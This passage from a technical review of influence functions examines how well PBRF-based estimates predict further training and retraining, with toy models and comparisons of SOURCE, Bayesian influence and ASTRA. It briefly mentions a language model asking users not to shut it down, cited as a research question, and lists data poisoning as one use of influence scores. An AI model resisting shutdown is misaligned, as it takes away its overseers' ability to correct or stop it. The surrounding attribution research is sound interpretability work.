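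In a separate test of whether further training measures something useful, they flipped 20% of the labels among the examples they left out. After one epoch, the measured effects separated flipped from correct labels almost perfectly on SST-2 (an AUROC of 0.995), fairly well on FICO (0.758) and only slightly better than chance on Folktables (0.627).

### Why close agreement with the PBRF need not carry over

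For perceptrons trained on datasets that included Concrete and Energy, Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates approximated the PBRF well. Wei and colleagues used the same two datasets and similar networks, and found that influence estimates predicted further training less accurately than dot products at their best. These findings are compatible because further training changes the model in ways that the PBRF rules out.

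The single-weight network, which stopped training at θˢ = 1 with an output of 1 and a target of 4, makes this easy to see. Give one example extra weight and continue training with very small steps. The table shows the resulting shift in θ per unit of ε, along with two estimates of it:

| Summed learning rate τ | Further training | Damped formula with λ = 1/τ | Dot-product method |
|---|---|---|---|
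| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The damped formula is the exact derivative of the PBRF in every row, but by the last row it is almost unrelated to the results of further training. The extra weight makes the network learn faster, so the reweighted run is ahead at first. But both runs end at θ = 2, which fits every example, so the lead disappears. In the PBRF, the other examples pull the output back towards 1 instead of onwards to 4, so the response to the extra weight persists.

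Once the model fits its data, the ordinary training loss also penalizes changes in predictions. Before then, training lowers the loss by changing the predictions. Both runs therefore move away from θˢ together, and the gradients of the training example and of the query change as they move. Subtracting one run from the other removes this shared movement but not its effect on how the model responds to z.

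The number of steps matters too, because each value of λ corresponds to a particular amount of training. Wei and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for LiSSA and the conjugate gradient method. On Concrete, their learning rate for further training was 0.03, so the matching λ is about 33 after one step. With damping that strong, the influence formula is close to a dot product in all but the steepest directions. After the full 500 epochs (about 4,000 steps), the matching λ is about 0.008. Their influence estimates therefore suited the end of the run, while the dot products suited its beginning, which may explain much of the pattern they found.

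On FICO, the learning rate was so low that the matching λ never fell below about 0.7. This may be why dot products continued to predict further training better than the influence estimates did there. Wei and colleagues noticed that more damping improved the match with further training, and suggested using λ to move between the two kinds of method.

For longer runs, a single λ and a single set of gradients may not be enough. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides training into segments, each with its own average gradient, Hessian and learning rate. It estimates the effect of removing data from the original training run, and it needs several saved checkpoints (six in their experiments), which people who download a finished model rarely have.

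The choice of optimizer also affects the result. The link between λ and the number of steps depends on plain gradient descent, whereas Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately and so favors different directions. When Wei and colleagues used Adam for further training, the influence estimates on Concrete and Energy peaked and then declined instead of holding steady as before. Correcting for the optimizer isn't straightforward. When Schioppa and colleagues built Adam's rescaling into their dot products for BERT, the predictions got worse.

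Another limitation is that the influence formula is symmetric. If the query is measured by its loss, swapping it with the training example leaves the score unchanged. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured influence directly by fine-tuning on one example at a time. The effects were roughly symmetric in a small image classifier, but generally not in Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. No choice of λ could make the formula reproduce this asymmetry, which could come from an optimizer that rescales gradients or from steps too large for a linear approximation.

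Two evaluations from late 2026 used standards other than continued training. *Groups Don't Move as One* used the PBRF. *Under the Influence* trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens and found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property that the query tested. Schioppa and colleagues and Wei and colleagues did test influence estimates against continued training, but the largest model in either group's tests was BERT, whose base version has about 110 million parameters.

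## Whether the response is worth estimating

An accurate estimate of the PBRF is only useful if the PBRF has some bearing on what the user wants to know. Someone who asks how a training example influenced a model may have any of three questions in mind:

- How sensitive is this particular trained model to the example?
- What would a new training run without the example produce?
- Which data caused the model to develop a certain behavior?

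For a given λ, the PBRF measures sensitivity by definition, although measuring it through further training can give a different result. Experiments are needed to determine whether the PBRF also helps predict new training runs or trace the origins of a behavior.

The two-weight model that predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ shows how far apart the answers can be. Training from a = b = 0 fits both of its examples exactly. The table shows the change in the prediction for the input (0, 1), depending on whether the training set contains that example once or twice:

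| Copies in the training set | PBRF, one copy removed | New run, one copy removed | New run, all copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The trained model is not sensitive to the example's weight in either case. A retrained model loses the prediction only if no copy of the example remains. With two copies, removing either one changes nothing, even though the model clearly learned the prediction from them. Similarly, a language model may have been trained on thousands of web pages that state the same fact. If no single page has much effect on the trained model or a retrained one, neither the PBRF nor leave-one-out retraining will show where the fact came from.

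### Uses that need only a ranking

Bae and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual uses of influence rarely require the exact result of retraining. Someone cleaning a dataset, for example, needs the wrongly labeled examples ranked near the top, but doesn't need the scores to match the loss of a retrained model.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" tests whether the PBRF can help find mislabeled data. The experiment trained a perceptron on a tenth of MNIST (6,000 images), with random labels on 10% of the images, and computed each image's self-influence. Checking the images in order of their PBRF scores uncovered over 80% of the mislabeled ones within the first 20% of the data. Someone could therefore find about 480 of 600 errors by checking 1,200 images, whereas checking 1,200 at random would find about 120. Influence function estimates performed similarly to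 the PBRF.

This is evidence for the PBRF itself and not only for the influence formula, because the directly computed response also found the errors. But it does not show that either is better than a simpler score, since random selection was the only baseline. A mislabeled image tends to have a higher loss and a larger gradient than a correctly labeled one. Sorting the images by loss might therefore find as many errors with far less computation.

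Bae and colleagues also list data poisoning among the uses of the PBRF. An attacker poisons data before someone else trains a model on it, so the attacker needs to know what a new training run would produce. The PBRF helps only if its ranking also holds for retraining. There is some evidence that it can for large groups, such as the high-scoring sentences that Dai and colleagues removed before retraining from scratch.

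### What a local response may miss

Grosse and colleagues raised the main objection themselves when they applied influence functions to language models in 2023. They tested how well their estimates matched the PBRF, but not how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they ultimately wanted to understand. Because the PBRF stays close to the trained weights, they expected influence functions to miss important nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of weights that together carry out a computation) and global reorganizations of a model's internal representations.

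Influence scores are likely to be small for documents that taught the model something it has since learned well. Suppose that a few hundred documents push a model to develop a circuit for copying names from earlier in a text. Once the circuit works, the model predicts these documents well, so their gradients and influence scores are small. The PBRF also penalizes departures from the trained model's predictions, including those the circuit produces. It therefore measures how the model would change from its present state, not how it reached that state.

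A reorganization can also be abrupt. In experiments on "grokking", small networks first memorize their training data and begin to generalize much later, sometimes suddenly. An example that made this change happen thousands of steps earlier may have no special effect on the network afterwards.

The objection matters because Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that asks its users not to shut it down is repeating passages from its training data or combining its knowledge in some more creative way. High influence scores identify the texts that would make such an answer more likely if the trained model were adjusted to give them more weight. To conclude that similar texts taught the model to answer this way, we have to assume that the data that would strengthen a behavior now resemble the data that first produced it. That seems plausible for gradual learning, but much less so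 for a behavior that appeared suddenly.

### Following the effect through training

Unrolled differentiation is an alternative that applies the step-by-step recursion for continued training to the whole training run, starting from the initial weights. It therefore requires neither convergence nor a unique minimum. But it takes a lot of computation, and by 2024 the largest model to which anyone was known to have applied it exactly had 300,000 parameters.

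SOURCE, the 2024 method by Bae and colleagues, saves most of this work by treating the learning rate, the average gradient of z and the average curvature as constant within each segment of training. Take two segments and a single direction in weight space that is an eigenvector of the curvature in both. The predicted shift from removing z is then

(1/N) [exp(−τ₂σ₂) · g₁(1 − exp(−τ₁σ₁))/σ₁ + g₂(1 − exp(−τ₂σ₂))/σ₂].

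Here g₁ and g₂ are the components of the average gradient of z along this direction in the two segments, σ₁ and σ₂ are the curvatures, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the summed learning rates. The factor exp(−τ₂σ₂) is the share of the early effect that remains after later training. If τ₂ is 100, about 90% remains where the curvature is 0.001, but only about 0.005% where it is 0.1. The influence formula uses only the gradient and curvature at θˢ, so it cannot be used to determine whether later training preserved or erased an example's early effect.

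Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE mainly with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on parts of the data. They trained models on 100 random subsets, each usually half of the training set, and repeated each run with 5 to 100 random seeds. For each subset, they added up the attribution scores of its members. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' average outputs on a query, averaged over many queries.

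The models ranged from a perceptron with 560,000 parameters to GPT-2 with 120 million. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions with EK-FAC, TracIn and two other methods. With scores averaged over ten trained models, it still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. But the correlations of all the methods dropped sharply for the removal of a single example.

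Two further tests used models for which the classical influence formula has little justification. In one, Bae and colleagues corrupted the targets in Concrete, relabeled 30% of Fashion-MNIST, and trained for only three epochs. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better on models trained close to convergence.

This result counts against relying on the PBRF to predict retraining. The PBRF was designed to give influence a clear meaning in a model that has not converged, but that does not ensure that the scores predict a new training run well. In this test, simpler scores that followed the course of training predicted retraining better. Some of the shortfall may come from EK-FAC rather than the PBRF, since Bae and colleagues did not compute the response directly.

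In the other test, they trained models in two stages on different data, such as digits rotated by four different angles followed by digits rotated by a fifth, and asked how removing images from the first stage would affect the final model's predictions on the second kind of data. Influence functions cannot represent the two stages, so Bae and colleagues pooled the data from both when computing them. SOURCE with a single training run usually beat the other methods, even when those averaged over ten runs.

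SOURCE also found more influential groups of examples. For 100 test examples that the original models classified correctly, Bae and colleagues removed the training examples with the highest scores and retrained. Removing the examples chosen by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing the same number chosen by the other methods.

With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions, although averaging the weights within each segment first reduces this. SOURCE also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. The survival factor therefore can't exceed 1, which means an early effect can persist or fade but not grow. This keeps the calculation stable, but it excludes the growth that Schioppa and colleagues observed when they reweighted examples and continued training. If new circuits form because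 small early differences grow, SOURCE will probably miss that too.

Even exact unrolling would not recover the missing effect in the a·x₁ + b·x₂ model. With one copy of each example and very small steps, b after a summed learning rate of τ is

1 − exp(−(½ + ε)τ),

where ε is the extra weight on the example with input (0, 1). The derivative at ε = 0 is τ exp(−τ/2), which is 0.74 at τ = 2 but only 0.0009 at τ = 20. Giving the example more or less weight changes how quickly b approaches 1, but not where it ends up. Only removing the example completely leaves b at 0, and a derivative at ε = 0 cannot detect this.

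### Treating retraining as random

Because training is random, the effect of removing training examples is partly due to chance in any single run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes predicting how the whole distribution of trained models would change. One can summarize this change by the change in the average output, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.

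The estimate starts with several models trained on all the data. Unrolled differentiation or the influence formula gives the change in each model's weights from removing an example. Adding that change to the weights produces models whose outputs approximate the distribution that retraining without the example would give.

Variation between training runs may also explain the poor results of leave-one-out tests. Suppose that removing an example changes the average output by 0.01, while the output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the example and one without it then has a standard deviation of 0.14, which hides the effect almost completely. Averaging over about 200 runs of each kind would reduce this noise to 0.01, the size of the effect.

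In an experiment with a small perceptron on the Concrete dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out results was close to zero for individual runs, but for averages over runs it approached 0.90 as the number of random seeds rose into the hundreds. The retrained models did not share seeds with the original ones, so the agreement did not depend on making the runs similar.

The 2022 comparisons used one retraining run per deletion, so noise may account for part of the mismatch that led Bae and colleagues to propose the PBRF. If so, the case for abandoning retraining as a target is weaker than it first appeared. However, the predictions in the Concrete experiment came from unrolled differentiation, not the damped influence formula. And even if noise was the main problem, very few people can do hundreds of training runs to check a score, whereas the PBRF avoids most of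 this noise by design.

Averages alone can also miss important effects. In a regression problem with one input variable, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. On MNIST, influence functions identified examples whose removal would reduce the variance of an output, but in a broader comparison, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well. A PBRF computed for a single trained model does not measure variance between runs.

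The same paper gives influence functions two justifications that do not involve the PBRF. One is its theorem on long training runs, which assumes gradually decreasing learning rates. If the weights settle at a local minimum, then under further conditions the response from unrolled differentiation converges to

−H⁺ ∇L(z, θ⋆)

plus a part that lies in exactly flat directions. The pseudoinverse H⁺ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian and ignores the rest. In a test on Concrete, the correlation between the two kinds of prediction reached about 0.90 late in training, and it was higher for smaller learning rates. The unpredictable part in flat directions had almost no effect on the outputs.

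The other justification assumes that training produces weights θ with probability proportional to exp(−βR(θ)), with β > 0. When β is large, nearly all of the probability is near the global minima of the training loss. Reweighting an example changes this distribution slightly. The paper proves that, for small ε, no smooth shift of the weights turns the old distribution into the new one more accurately, as measured by KL divergence, than the shift given by the influence function.

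Unlike the PBRF, both results connect the influence formula to new training runs. But they concern the undamped Hessian at a minimum of the training loss, while the PBRF leads to G + λI at whatever point training stopped, so only the PBRF applies to a model that stopped early. The two formulas nearly coincide if the model fits its training data perfectly and λ is small.

The convergence theorem also assumes that the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are bounded away from zero, but deep networks have many eigenvalues close to it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the response along a direction with a curvature of 0.000001 takes about 10 million steps to get 63% of the way to its limit. The theorem therefore describes the response over ordinary training lengths much better in directions of higher curvature than in nearly flat ones.

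### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a curvature matrix altogether. Instead of one set of final weights, they consider a distribution of weights around θˢ, with probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²).

Weights with a low training loss are more likely, and the second term, whose strength is γ, keeps them close to the trained model. The influence of z is the rate at which the average loss on a query changes when z gets more weight. Differentiating the average with respect to this weight gives

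−E[L(z, θ) L(q, θ)] + E[L(z, θ)] E[L(q, θ)] = −Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ)),

where E is the average over the distribution. If small changes to the weights tend to raise or lower both losses together, the covariance is positive, and more weight on z lowers the loss on the query.

The connection with the ordinary formula is easy to see in one direction. Suppose that the average training loss has curvature σ and that the losses on z and q are linear with slopes g and s. The weights then follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(Nσ + γ), so the score is

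−gs/(Nσ + γ) = −(1/N) · gs/(σ + λ), with λ = γ/N.

This is the damped influence estimate for adding a copy of z. Kreer and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which the covariance is a series whose first term is damped influence.

The later terms matter when an example's gradient is zero. In the a·x₁ + b·x₂ model with one copy of each example, the loss on the second example is ½(b − 1)². Its gradient is zero at b = 1, so the influence formula gives the example no effect on its own loss. With γ = 1, b varies around 1 with variance ½, and the example's covariance score for its own loss is −0.125. The score is nonzero because the example helps keep b near 1. If the training set contains a second copy, the score shrinks to about −0.056, because the other copy also helps keep b near 1. The score shows that the model depends on the example, but not that a new run without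 the example would end at b = 0.

To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues add random noise to ordinary gradient steps while pulling the weights back towards θˢ, and periodically record the model's losses on the training examples and queries. This method needs no separate gradient for each example and works for any differentiable model, whereas standard EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. EK-FAC still takes less compute when there are many queries, because its compute-heavy preparation happens only once. The covariance method is better suited to a few queries or to scores for individual tokens.

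In retraining experiments, the covariance scores matched the best classical influence estimates and often beat them. The results were stable across a wide range of sampling settings. For the image classifier Inception-v1, the covariance method and EK-FAC often picked similar or identical training images. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the covariance method linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals with their spellings.

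The target is close but not identical to the PBRF. The distribution favors weights with a lower training loss rather than weights that preserve the model's current predictions. If training stopped early, the sampled weights will drift towards a better fit, and the scores will include some of the effect of further training. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose γ or the temperature, which controls how widely the weights spread. Both settings help define the target, just as λ helps define the PBRF.

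### Whether a more accurate inverse predicts retraining better

A more accurate inverse of G + λI brings an influence estimate closer to the derivative of the PBRF. If it also brings the estimate closer to the results of retraining, the PBRF must contain some information about retraining.

In a simple model where the solver's errors are unrelated to the retraining results, the correlation between the estimates and retraining equals the correlation between the estimates and exact influence multiplied by the correlation between exact influence and retraining. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the estimates have a correlation of 0.48 with retraining. A perfect solver would raise that only to 0.6, because exact influence, which the solver is estimating, is itself imperfectly correlated with retraining.

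Wang and colleagues compared EK-FAC with ASTRA, their more accurate solver, on seven tasks, including regression, image classification and fine-tuning GPT-2. EK-FAC gives the same result as ASTRA's first step from zero, so the comparison tests whether the further steps help. They measured this with the LDS, using 100 random halves of the data and 100 queries per task. For GPT-2 alone, this required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

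ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting. Scores from a single model reached about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised them to 0.6. The largest improvement was on the convolutional network, where EK-FAC needs extra assumptions, such as treating derivatives at different positions in an image as uncorrelated.

Wang and colleagues also tested which part of the inverse matters. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they kept only the directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Discarding the low-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. The LDS also kept rising after the solver had converged in the high-curvature directions, as the solver made progress in the lower-curvature ones. The gain in predicting retraining therefore came at least partly from solving the equation for G + λI more accurately, including in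 the directions where solvers that use little compute are least accurate.

These results suggest that the exact influence function estimate predicts the effect of changing large parts of the data moderately well, even in networks that violate the classical assumptions. They are weaker evidence for the PBRF in particular, for three reasons.

The same formula follows from SOURCE with a single segment, and Wang and colleagues took their damping from SOURCE. Good predictions therefore support the formula with a λ that matches the length of training, but they are not evidence that the PBRF explains the formula's success better than unrolled differentiation does.

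The LDS also adds up scores for single examples, even though each retraining run leaves out half the data. It therefore tests the tangent to the PBRF rather than the PBRF itself, and the two may be far apart when so much data is removed. Choi and colleagues' corrections for groups bring estimates closer to the PBRF, but not necessarily closer to the results of retraining.

An estimate closer to the PBRF does not always predict retraining better. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the rankings improved with a more accurate approximation to G, which moves the estimate towards the PBRF. Replacing G with H also improved them, even though it moves the estimate away from the PBRF. The best target for predicting retraining may therefore be something other than the PBRF.

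Negative results are harder to interpret. According to Wang and colleagues, influence functions computed with LiSSA have done poorly in several published comparisons, sometimes worse than plain dot products, even though LiSSA makes fewer assumptions about the curvature than EK-FAC. Poor tuning could explain these results even if G + λI is the right matrix to invert. LiSSA's LDS depended strongly on its learning rate, the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets, and a badly tuned solver may stop far from the solution. A cruder solver could also do better by accident, for instance if its extra damping suited the length of training.

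None of this affects someone who only wants to know how sensitive a particular model is to its training data. For that purpose, an accurate solution is better than an inaccurate one whether or not it predicts retraining.

Averaging scores over several models can even be counterproductive here. It improves the LDS because the retraining results are also averaged over random seeds, so both averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce. But if one model learned to rely on an unusual example and the others did not, averaging would hide that reliance, which is what the model's user wanted to find.
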